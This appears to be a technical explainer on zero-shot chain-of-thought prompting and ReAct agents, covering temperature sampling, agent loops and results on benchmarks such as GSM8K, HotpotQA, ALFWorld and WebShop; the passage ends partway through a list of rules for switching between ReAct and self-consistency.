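# Zero-shot chain-of-thought and ReAct in language-model agents: how they work, how they change the choice of action, and how reliable they are at different temperatures

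## Language models as agents, and what temperature does

Zero-shot chain-of-thought and ReAct both prompt a language model to write out reasoning before it answers or acts. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced zero-shot chain-of-thought, which adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question and shows the model no solved examples. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for models that act in an environment, such as a text game or a website. The model alternates written thoughts with actions and their results.

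Both methods date from 2022, when models usually reasoned in writing only when prompted to. Many current models do so unprompted, but researchers can still measure whether writing a thought first leads to better actions, and how consistent those actions are when the same agent repeats a task. That consistency depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in what a model writes.

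### Drawing the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so each token can affect the ones after it. The model generates answers, thoughts and commands in this same way.

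Temperature, written T, enters between the logits and the probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

so that pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. A lower temperature sharpens them in favour of the leading token and a higher one flattens them, as Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) set out in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. Settings typically run from 0 to 2, according to *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024).

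*Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (2023) derives an equivalent form that doesn't need logits, in which each probability at T = 1 is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum of 0.46 gives the first column below. At T = 2 the power is 1/2, so the same steps apply to square roots.

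| Option | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes the odds between the options but never their order. The first option is 6 times as likely as the third at T = 1, 36 times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 2.4 times as likely at T = 2. The size of the effect depends on the probabilities at T = 1. If one token has 0.99 and the only other has 0.01, raising the temperature to 2 still leaves the likelier token at about 0.91. Two options at exactly 0.50 each stay at 0.50 at every temperature above zero, so lowering the temperature does little to settle a choice on which the model is evenly split.

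Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. It is the limit of the formula as T approaches 0. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to decode greedily. The most probable token can still be a bad choice, so an agent that decodes greedily can make the same mistake every time.

Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output from a hosted model. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1 (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum). In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines traced most of the variation to server load. The number of requests a server processes together changes from moment to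 moment, which changes the arithmetic. A tiny difference in the logits can then change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text can differ as a result.

Temperature is also seldom the only setting that affects sampling. Top-k sampling restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling restricts it to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p; *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines both. Either one excludes improbable tokens that the model might otherwise pick at a high temperature. Two experiments at T = 1 may therefore involve rather different amounts of randomness if their top-k or top-p settings differ.

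### From text to action

An agent is a language model run in a loop. A program carries out the model's output as an action, then feeds what the environment returns, called an observation, back to the model. The model's context is all the text it receives at each turn, including its instructions and the interaction so far.

In ALFWorld, a text game, a model might be given the household task of putting a pillow in the armchair. The context opens with the task, a description of the room and a list of permitted commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes a prompt of this sort, which lists ten skills, including going to an object and taking one object from another, and instructs the model to return only a skill after the word "Action:". If the model writes that word and then a command to go to the coffee table, a small program called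 the parser extracts the command and passes it to the game. The game returns a sentence describing what is on the table, the program adds the command and this sentence to the context, and the model runs again.

The loop stops when the task is complete or when the agent reaches a limit, usually on the number of steps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that can keep calling models and tools indefinitely because no effective limit covers the loop.

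Yao and colleagues write the context at step t as

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation and each a an action. The agent's policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), is the probability that it takes action aₜ given that context. The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, but in the agents described here the model's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a task. With the weights and the sampling settings fixed, only a change in the context can change the policy from one step to the next. That is the opening for a written thought, which alters the context and leaves the environment alone.

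*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for training agents that operate phones, explicitly links token probabilities to action probabilities. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. The parser then maps the text to an action. Many texts can map to the same action, for instance the same command preceded by different reasoning, so the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that map to it.

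Temperature therefore acts on tokens, and only indirectly on actions, so greedy decoding (temperature 0) does not always choose the agent's most probable action. For example, a model might give the first word "go" a probability of 0.6 and "open" 0.4. After "go", three destinations are possible, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but after "open", only one drawer is possible. Opening the drawer is the most probable action, at 0.40, but greedy decoding chooses "go" and then the most probable destination, an action with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

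Researchers draw the line between agent and environment in different places. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models built for agent work, treats one entire completion by the model, including its reasoning, as an action, and all the software that then handles the completion as part of the environment. Yao and colleagues instead treat a thought as a separate kind of action that produces no observation. This difference mainly affects what counts as a step. How the software handles the history matters more. It may shorten or summarise the history to fit the model's input limit, as Beechey and colleagues allow for in their definition, so a thought from early in a run can directly influence a later action only if the software has kept it.

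Low temperature carries a risk in a loop that it does not carry on a single question, because the agent may meet the same situation again and repeat its mistake. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) observed in *ALFWorld* that a failed command returns only the uninformative message "Nothing happens", and that a fully deterministic agent tends to issue the same wrong command again. After a failure, their own agent, which was not a modern prompted language model, switched to beam search, a method that tracks several candidate texts at once. Yao and colleagues saw ReAct agents get stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions and suspected greedy decoding was the cause, but did not test this. Sampling at a higher temperature can break the repetition, but one unlikely token early on can then lead to a different observation and a different run.

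### Prompts with and without examples, and models trained to reason

The terms zero-shot and few-shot describe what the prompt contains. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined them in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. A few-shot prompt includes solved examples of the task, typically between 10 and 100 in their experiments, while a zero-shot prompt includes only an instruction in ordinary language. The model's weights do not change in either case, so "learning" from the examples means only continuing a text that contains them.

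For an agent, a solved example (an exemplar) is usually a full trajectory, the record of a run from first observation to last action. Yao and colleagues wrote six of these by hand, including thoughts, for one of their question-answering tests. ReAct as published is therefore a few-shot method, so comparing it directly with zero-shot chain-of-thought doesn't separate the effect of acting from the effect of the examples. Exemplars also show which commands exist, how to format them, and what a sensible search looks like. To isolate the effect of the thoughts, one has to keep the same exemplars and delete only the thoughts. Yao and colleagues also did this and called the result Act, though a plainer name is action-only prompting.

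An ordinary chat model answers directly unless the prompt elicits reasoning. Since 2024 there have also been reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to generate a chain of thought before their final answer (*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, 2026). This training suits tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution and reward a match. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that made this approach central. Some developers offer both kinds of model, and *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares "thinking" variants with ordinary "instruct" variants.

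If an experimenter removes the thoughts from the prompt, an ordinary model will mostly stop writing them, but a reasoning model may still reason at length before each action, out of the user's sight or in a separate field. An "action-only" result from a reasoning model was therefore produced without thoughts only if the experimenter also switched off the built-in reasoning.

### Four test environments

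Much of the evidence on thoughts and actions comes from a handful of benchmarks.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, such as which band a musician belonged to before the one he was in when he died. In the agent version, the model receives only the question and can search for an article, look up a string of text within it, or give a final answer.

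ALFWorld is a simulated household with six types of task, in which an agent types commands to find objects and move, clean, heat, cool or examine them. Researchers usually report the share of games the agent completes out of 134, all set in rooms that do not appear in the training games.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions, each describing something to buy. The agent searches, clicks and buys a product, and its score is the share of the requirements that the product meets. Only a perfect score counts as a success. Expert human shoppers succeeded 59.6% of the time.

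SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. OpenAI and a team of engineers selected them from the 2,294 in the original *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The agent receives a report or request along with the project's code, and must change the code to pass tests that the agent cannot see. These tests check that the code now behaves as requested and that what worked before still works.

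SWE-bench Verified is the closest of these to paid work, and its scores need the most care to interpret. The best score had reached 80.9% by the time OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model it examined could also reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

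Memorised fixes and faulty tests distort absolute scores more than they distort a comparison of one model with and without thoughts, because they are present on both sides of the comparison. They still tend to make the measured difference too small, because a thought can do little to help on a task that the model solves from memory or whose tests reject every correct solution.

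## Zero-shot chain-of-thought: the procedure and its results on questions

In zero-shot chain-of-thought, as Kojima and colleagues published it, the software prompts the model twice. The first prompt uses the phrase "Let's think step by step" to elicit reasoning, and the second asks for the answer. A parser then extracts the answer from the model's output. The wording of the prompts and the behaviour of the parser both affect the measured accuracy, sometimes as much as the reasoning does.

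### Two prompts and a parser

The first prompt gives the question after "Q:" and then starts the answer with "A: Let's think step by step." Because the answer already opens with this phrase, the model is more likely to continue with reasoning than with just a number.

For the second prompt, the software joins the question, the phrase and the model's reasoning, then adds the beginning of a conclusion that suits the kind of answer. Arithmetic problems get "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and multiple-choice questions get "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model completes the sentence, and the parser keeps the first number, capital letter, or yes or no it finds, so it records "probably 375 and 376" as 375.

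One test set, MultiArith, contains 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Adam buys 2 boxes of chocolate candy and 5 boxes of caramel candy, with 4 pieces in each box, and the model has to work out how many pieces he has. After the first prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, multiplied 2 by 4 to get 8 pieces of chocolate, multiplied 5 by 4 to get 20 pieces of caramel, and added the two to get 28. It then began repeating the total but stopped mid-sentence, probably because Kojima and colleagues limited each output to 128 tokens. The software added the arithmetic conclusion to the text so far, the model wrote 28, and the parser recorded the correct answer. The limit led to a wrong answer on a problem about chocolate bars, where the model used up its tokens setting up an algebraic variable and then answered $12 instead of $18.

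Plain zero-shot prompting, the baseline, puts "The answer (arabic numerals) is" straight after the question, which leaves no room for working.

In few-shot chain-of-thought, which Wei and colleagues introduced earlier in 2022, the prompt contains several solved problems with the working written out, each ending in "The answer is" and the result. The model continues the pattern for a new problem. One prompt is enough because the examples also show the answer format, but somebody has to write suitable examples for each kind of task. When Kojima and colleagues put examples from a commonsense quiz before MultiArith problems, the model solved 27.0% of the problems, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic examples and 78.7% with the zero-shot phrase.

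### The results of 2022

On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 solved 17.7% of the problems with plain prompting and 78.7% when the phrase "Let's think step by step" was added. On GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school word problems, the phrase raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight examples that showed only the answers raised accuracy to 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. Eight examples that also showed the reasoning, a method called few-shot chain-of-thought, raised it to 93.0% and 48.7%. On both sets, the phrase alone produced about four-fifths of that improvement over plain prompting.

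Accuracy improved little or not at all on problems that need only one step. On AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems, it fell slightly, from 72.2% to 69.6%. It also fell on CommonsenseQA, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Some of the largest gains in the paper depend heavily on the baseline's wording. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, plain prompting got 12.7% right, far below chance. With the phrase added, accuracy was 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues shortened the baseline's "The answer (Yes or No) is" to "The answer is", plain prompting reached 54.3% and the advantage disappeared. On a task that requires tracking a coin through four possible flips, the same change cut the gain from 79 percentage points to 34. The arithmetic results hardly changed, so they remain the best evidence that the written steps themselves helped.

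The model could also reach the right result and then continue to a wrong answer. In one problem, a restaurant charges $5 per adult meal and lets children eat free, and the task is to find the cost for a group of 15 that includes 8 children. The model correctly calculated that 7 adults would cost $35, but then added the 8 children and answered 43. On commonsense questions, it often failed to choose a single option. When asked what would satisfy someone's curiosity, it ended with "A, B, C, D, or E". The parser kept the A, which happened to be correct, so the answer counted as right.

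### Trigger phrases and model size

Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 different phrases on MultiArith. The table gives a selection.

| Phrase before the model's reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
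| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| (no phrase) | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Extra text does not help by itself, since an irrelevant phrase left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Phrases worked when they led the model to write out a solution. A single word could do that, though removing "step by step" lowered accuracy by 21 points. These figures all come from one model and one set of problems, so the exact ranking may not carry over to others.

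The effect also depended on the model's size and training. On GSM8K, adding the phrase raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 2.1% to 2.4% at 8 billion parameters, from 7.0% to 10.5% at 62 billion, and from 12.5% to 43.0% at 540 billion. Small models wrote steps too, but the steps were poor. With the phrase, text-davinci-001 solved 47.8% of MultiArith, while text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on different data, solved 78.7%.

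*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model size needed has since fallen, partly because developers now fine-tune models on chains of thought. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters now solve most GSM8K problems.

### What the instruction adds to recent models

That same fine-tuning has made the instruction less useful, because many models now write out their working without it. Two papers measured how much it still helps. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three mid-sized models on GSM8K problems alone, and then on the same problems with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's response. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, with the phrase at the end of the question.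 None of the models below is a reasoning model.

| Model | Tested by | GSM8K without the phrase | GSM8K with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Kojima and colleagues | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pushkin and colleagues | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Khan and colleagues | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pushkin and colleagues | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Khan and colleagues | 84.5% | 84.5% |
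| Mathstral-7B | Pushkin and colleagues | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Khan and colleagues | 86.8% | 87.0% |

In the larger test, the phrase changed the GSM8K accuracy of 17 of the 20 models by less than 2.5 points, and the three exceptions were small models that gained between 4 and 8 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained 14 points in one test and almost nothing in the other, but reached about the same accuracy in both because its accuracy without the phrase was lower in the first. Pushkin and colleagues print a response in which Llama, given only the problem, began with a wrong answer of 16 litres, worked out the correct 15 litres, and still gave 16 as its final answer. One guess that fits both sets of results is that Llama more often put its working before its answer under the prompt that Khan and colleagues used, so the phrase had nothing left to add there.

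Solved examples have lost even more of their value. With worked examples from the GSM8K training set, Mathstral scored at most 74.2%, almost 10 points below its score when given only the problem. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style and format of the examples distracts a model from the problem. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise found that examples no longer improve strong models' mathematical reasoning and mainly make the answer match the expected format.

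Answer format can affect scores in such comparisons more than any other factor. With one solved example in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% when a program searched its output for GSM8K's answer marker, and 86.9% when a second prompt asked for the final number. Some of the more extreme results in the larger test therefore call for caution. In that test, GPT-4.1 fell from 80.3% to 67.7% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions with five options, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini rose from 83.1% to 85.0%. Gemma3-12B fell from 85.4% to 32.8% on one multiple-choice benchmark and rose from 23.7% to 57.6% on another. Khan and colleagues used a single prompt and a parser that generally took the first suitable letter or number, so a letter in the model's reasoning could count as its answer.

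The instruction is largely redundant for reasoning models. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) cite a finding by Meincke and colleagues that explicit chain-of-thought prompts help such models only minimally. They also tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems at four temperatures, with and without "Solve this step by step". With built-in reasoning switched on, the model succeeded in 85 of 156 attempts with the instruction and 87 of 156 without it. Salah and Muneer stress that the instruction hurt at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.7 and helped at 1.0, but chance could easily produce such a pattern, since the gap was never more than three problems out of 39 and they collected only one response per problem in each setting.

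### Tasks on which written reasoning lowers accuracy

The weak results on commonsense questions in 2022 were typical. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues (2025) combined results from over 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chain-of-thought gave large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

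Reasoning makes models perform worse on some tasks. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists three that Liu and colleagues identified using psychology research: learning an artificial grammar from examples, describing faces, and learning rules that have exceptions. People also tend to do worse on tasks like these when they put their thinking into words.

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested MedGemma, a model trained on medical text, on 4,183 medical questions. Step-by-step prompting turned 512 wrong answers into right ones and 750 right answers into wrong ones, a net loss of 238 correct answers, or 5.7 percentage points. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model's reasoning correctly named the condition and its antidote, atropine, but then chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. In the restaurant problem, the model also had the right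 result before it finished writing. Built-in reasoning can make results worse too, as *SyntaxBench* (2026) found when Qwen3.6-27B checked whether words were palindromes.

### Temperature and single answers

Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout their main experiments, so the model produced one chain of reasoning per question and an early mistake could determine the answer. Self-consistency, a method from Wang and colleagues (2022), samples many chains and takes the most common final answer. It needs a temperature above zero because greedy decoding would produce the same chain each time. With 40 sampled chains per question, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.0% to 70.1%. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the phrase alone had not changed the model's accuracy of 63.1%, but voting raised it to 80.5%.

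The vote works because many different chains can lead to the same answer. If x is the question, z a chain of reasoning and y an answer, then

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z),

and the most common answer in a large sample is an estimate of the y with the highest total. Suppose 40% of chains reach the right answer and the rest scatter evenly over six wrong ones. A single sampled chain is right 40% of the time, but each wrong answer gets only about 10% of the votes, so a large vote is almost always right. If instead 45% of chains share one misreading of the question, the vote will almost always be wrong. Self-consistency therefore removes scattered errors and entrenches common ones.

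Sampling only one chain gives no such benefit, and average accuracy then often depends little on temperature. According to Salah and Muneer, Renze and Guven tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no significant differences between temperatures of 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per question from Qwen3-4B at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and average accuracy was nearly identical across them.

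Wu and colleagues found that each hard question had its own best temperature. Their example is a problem about counting the zeros of a function, which Qwen3-4B solved in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. The example is weak, because a model with a success rate of 2 in 1,024 would still fail all 1,024 attempts about one time in seven. Their comparison of sampling budgets is stronger evidence. On the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples at a single temperature solved no additional problems, whereas spreading samples over many temperatures solved two more.

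Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, mapped this in more detail for four models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They plotted the chance of solving each question against temperature and almost always found a single peak. At temperature 0 the output is in principle fixed, so the chance is either 1 or 0. For some questions it starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises, while for others it starts at 0, rises to a peak and then falls. Many questions in the second group are fairly easy and peak just above temperature 0. Greedy decoding always fails on these, but a little randomness gives the model a good chance of solving them.

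Orly and colleagues define the hardness of a question at a given temperature as

H = −1 / ln(1 − P),

where P is the chance that one attempt succeeds. H is the number of attempts that gives about a 63% chance of at least one success, so a question with P = 0.01 has a hardness of about 100. Harder questions work well in a narrower range of temperatures and share fewer good temperatures with each other, but both trends are only logarithmic. As a result, the best possible mixture of temperatures beat any fixed one by only about 10% at some numbers of attempts. Choosing one temperature to suit the number of attempts recovered much of that. These gains also presuppose that something can recognise the correct attempt among the failures. A system that must act on its first answer cannot collect them.

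Temperature affects average accuracy for some models on some tasks. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) had models write simulation programs for mechanical systems such as a Newton's cradle, then ran each program and compared it with an expert's version. They tested six models at 12 temperatures between 0 and 1, using 50 task templates with 20 sets of random parameters each. Temperature barely affected two Gemma 4 models. The others became less accurate as it rose when they answered without built-in reasoning, and ministral-3 fell furthest, from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1. With 1,000 tasks per setting, a 12-point drop is well beyond sampling error. The type of task may partly explain these declines. One wrong function argument can stop a program from running, so an improbable token can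 break a long program at many points, while a chain of reasoning in ordinary language can often still reach the right answer despite an odd word.

### From an answer to an action

In an agent, the model receives a description of a situation instead of a question and responds with a command. The designer instructs the model to reason first and then output exactly one permitted action, for instance on a final line that begins with "Action:". In a bandit problem or a simple game, the action may be a single letter. This use is close to the method's origins, since the trigger "First," in the table above came from work in which Ahn and colleagues prompted a language model to list steps for a robot.

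The instruction has to tell the model to reason first, because reasoning can affect an action only if the model writes it before the action. "Let's think step by step" does not guarantee this order in a chat model. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), each prompt ended with the phrase, but GPT-4 sometimes wrote no reasoning or gave its score before its reasons. Explicitly requiring reasons before the score corrected the order, but GPT-4's scores still matched people's judgements less well than they did without any reasoning. Grok-4.1 was also told to solve a problem step by step, but in one response printed by Salah and Muneer, it gave its final answer first and explained it afterwards.

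Requiring exactly one action guards against answers like "A, B, C, D, or E". On a benchmark, a parser that takes the first match would record this answer as A, which would be correct only by chance. In an agent, the same parser could select a command that the model mentioned only to reject, and the agent would then carry it out, for example by opening a drawer it had already searched. A safer parser reads only the text after the last "Action:" marker and checks it against the list of permitted commands. If it finds no valid command, or more than one, it returns an error message and lets the model try again.

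A designer can also keep the two separate prompts, one for the thought and one for the action. This takes an extra call to the model at every step, but it allows a different temperature for each, such as sampling the thought and decoding the action greedily. Self-consistency can be used here too. The software samples several thoughts, each with its own action, and carries out the most common action. The vote has to come before the agent acts, because a later vote cannot undo an action such as buying the wrong product.

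## ReAct: alternating thoughts, actions and observations

ReAct lets an agent use a turn to write down a thought instead of acting. Yao and colleagues introduced thoughts because the right action can depend on a long record in ways that a model struggles to work out while writing a short command. In one of their examples, an agent that could only act gathered information for a question with three actions but could not infer the answer from the results.

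### Thoughts as a kind of action

Let A be the set of actions that the environment accepts, such as the commands of a text game, and let L be the set of all possible texts. ReAct enlarges the agent's action set from A to

Â = A ∪ L.

If the agent takes an ordinary action aₜ from A, the environment returns an observation and both join the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

If it writes a thought âₜ from L, only the thought joins the context:

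cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

A thought therefore cannot complete a task or break anything by itself. It can only change what the agent does later.

Because L is unlimited, an agent that learned only by trial and error would have to find the useful thoughts among endless useless ones. Yao and colleagues avoided this by using PaLM-540B, which had already learned from human writing, and showing it one to six examples of the task with thoughts included. To write an example, a person solves a task and types out their reasoning along the way.

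*ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023) provides code for running ReAct with GPT-3. In the ALFWorld version, a line that starts with "think:" is a thought. The program sends every line to the game, including thoughts, but replaces the game's response to a thought with an uninformative "OK." Each thought uses one of the 49 turns the program allows, so frequent thoughts leave the agent fewer turns for commands.

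### The loop in code

The version for HotpotQA, the question-answering benchmark, works roughly as follows.

```
context = instructions + examples + question
repeat for i = 1 to 7:
    text = model(context + "Thought i:"), stopping at "Observation i:"
    if text contains "Action i:":
        split text there into thought and action
    else:
        thought = first line of text
        action = model(context + thought + "Action i:"), stopping at the line's end
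    observation = environment(action)
    context = context + thought + action + observation
    if action was finish[answer]: end the run
if the run has not ended: submit an empty answer
```

The program has to stop the model at "Observation" and insert the real result. Every example in the prompt continues from an action to an observation, so without the stop the model would probably write its own observation, such as a made-up Wikipedia paragraph.

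The parser splits the text into a thought and an action. If it can't find an action, the program calls the model again with "Action i:" already written, so the model only has to complete the line. Yao set the temperature to 0 and limited each call to 100 tokens. A long thought could use up that limit before the model wrote its action, and the second call also handles that case.

A run normally ends when the agent uses the finish action. If the agent has not done so after seven steps, the program submits an empty answer, which counts as wrong. Yao and colleagues chose this limit because more steps did not improve the results. A step here includes a thought, an action and an observation. In ALFWorld, a thought and a command take separate turns, so the two limits are not directly comparable.

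### Dense thoughts: searching Wikipedia

For question answering, Yao and colleagues put a thought before every action, an arrangement they call dense thoughts. The program enforces it by writing "Thought i:" itself at the start of each step. The agent then has three actions:

- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article with that name, or up to five similar titles if there is no such article.
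- lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, much like the search function in a browser.
- finish[answer] submits an answer and ends the run.

Yao and colleagues deliberately made these tools weaker than the best retrieval systems of the time because they wanted the agent to search as a person would and to reason about what to look for next.

In one of the handwritten examples, the task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first thought is a plan to find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation. The search for the orogeny returns a description that doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the second thought is to look up that phrase. The lookup gives the High Plains as the area. A search for "High Plains" leads to a page that lists two different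 regions, so the next thought is to choose the one in the United States. The article on that region gives elevations from 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the last thought is that this range is the answer.

A thought can also connect an observation to the question. In FEVER, a benchmark where agents check claims against Wikipedia, one claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The ReAct agent and the action-only agent both searched for the film. The ReAct agent wrote that the film dated from 2007 and correctly rejected the claim, while the action-only agent accepted it.

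An agent can still reason badly from real observations. Another question was which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. The agent's search for San Marco returned a district of Venice, and its search for About Time found nothing. It then wrote that About Time was a 2013 film and concluded that San Marco came first. The benchmark counted the run as a success because this was the expected answer, although the agent had learned nothing about either game.

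### Sparse thoughts: a household task

An ALFWorld task can involve more than 50 locations and take even an expert program more than 50 steps. A thought before every command would use up many turns and add little, for example while the agent is checking a row of cabinets. The ALFWorld examples therefore contain thoughts only where they are most useful, and the model chooses when to write one. Each turn starts with just ">", after which the model can write either "think:" or a command.

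In the first figure of the ReAct paper, the task involves finding a pepper shaker. In its first thought, the agent splits the goal into parts and recalls where pepper shakers are usually found. On its eighth turn, it writes another thought to record its progress and moves on to the next part of the plan. The action-only agent does not account for the pepper shaker not being in the sink, so it keeps issuing commands that make no sense.

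Yao and colleagues also print full runs of a similar task, putting a clean knife on a countertop. The ReAct agent succeeded with 5 thoughts and 16 commands.

| Thought, in brief | Purpose | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|
| Find and take a knife, clean it in the sink, then put it on a countertop | Split the goal | Wrote another thought |
| A knife may be in a cabinet or drawer, on a countertop or in several other places; start with cabinet 1 | Recall likely places and set a search order | Went to six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops |
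| Found a knife; take it | Track progress | Took the knife |
| Took the knife; clean it in the sink | Track progress | Went to the sink and cleaned the knife |
| Cleaned the knife; put it on countertop 1 | Track progress | Went to countertop 1 and put the knife there |

The action-only agent found the knife sooner, with its second command instead of its eleventh, because it went straight to the countertops. It picked up the knife, went back to the first countertop and tried to clean the knife in the sink from there. The game printed "Nothing happens." The agent then tried to take a second knife, tried to take the first one again while already holding it, and returned to the first countertop to repeat the failed cleaning command. It went through this cycle of six commands three times before the printed record ends, and never went to the sink.

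Yao and colleagues argue that a thought would have recorded that the agent had the knife and needed to go to the sink next, which fits the two runs. But the list of likely places did not speed up the search. The ReAct agent passed three closed cabinets and three closed drawers without opening them, so it would have missed a knife inside.

The action-only condition may not have been entirely free of thoughts. The paper's example of an action-only prompt for cleaning tasks still contains one, about putting a clean lettuce on the dining table. If the experiment used the same text, this would tend to make the measured benefit of thoughts slightly too small.

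Sparse thoughts also appear in the runs on WebShop, the simulated online shop. In one run, the task was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. The action-only agent bought the first result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85, and scored 0.125 out of 1. The ReAct agent wrote a thought comparing the first three results with the request and chose a product that turned out to come in the right flavour and pack size. In its next thought it named the pack of 6 as suitable, but it then selected the pack of 16 and got a perfect score, so an agent does not always do what it has just written.

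### Switching between ReAct and self-consistency

With ReAct, a model can look facts up, but a failed search can derail its reasoning. Chain-of-thought allows more flexible reasoning, but the model relies on its memory and may invent facts. Yao and colleagues therefore combined ReAct with self-consistency, drawing 21 chains of thought per question at a temperature of 0.7. For HotpotQA, the chain-of-thought prompt was few-shot, but the reasoning in every example began with the zero-shot phrase "Let's think step by step". The FEVER examples left the phrase out.

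They tested two rules for switching:

- **ReAct first:** if the agent does not give an answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, use self-consistency instead.
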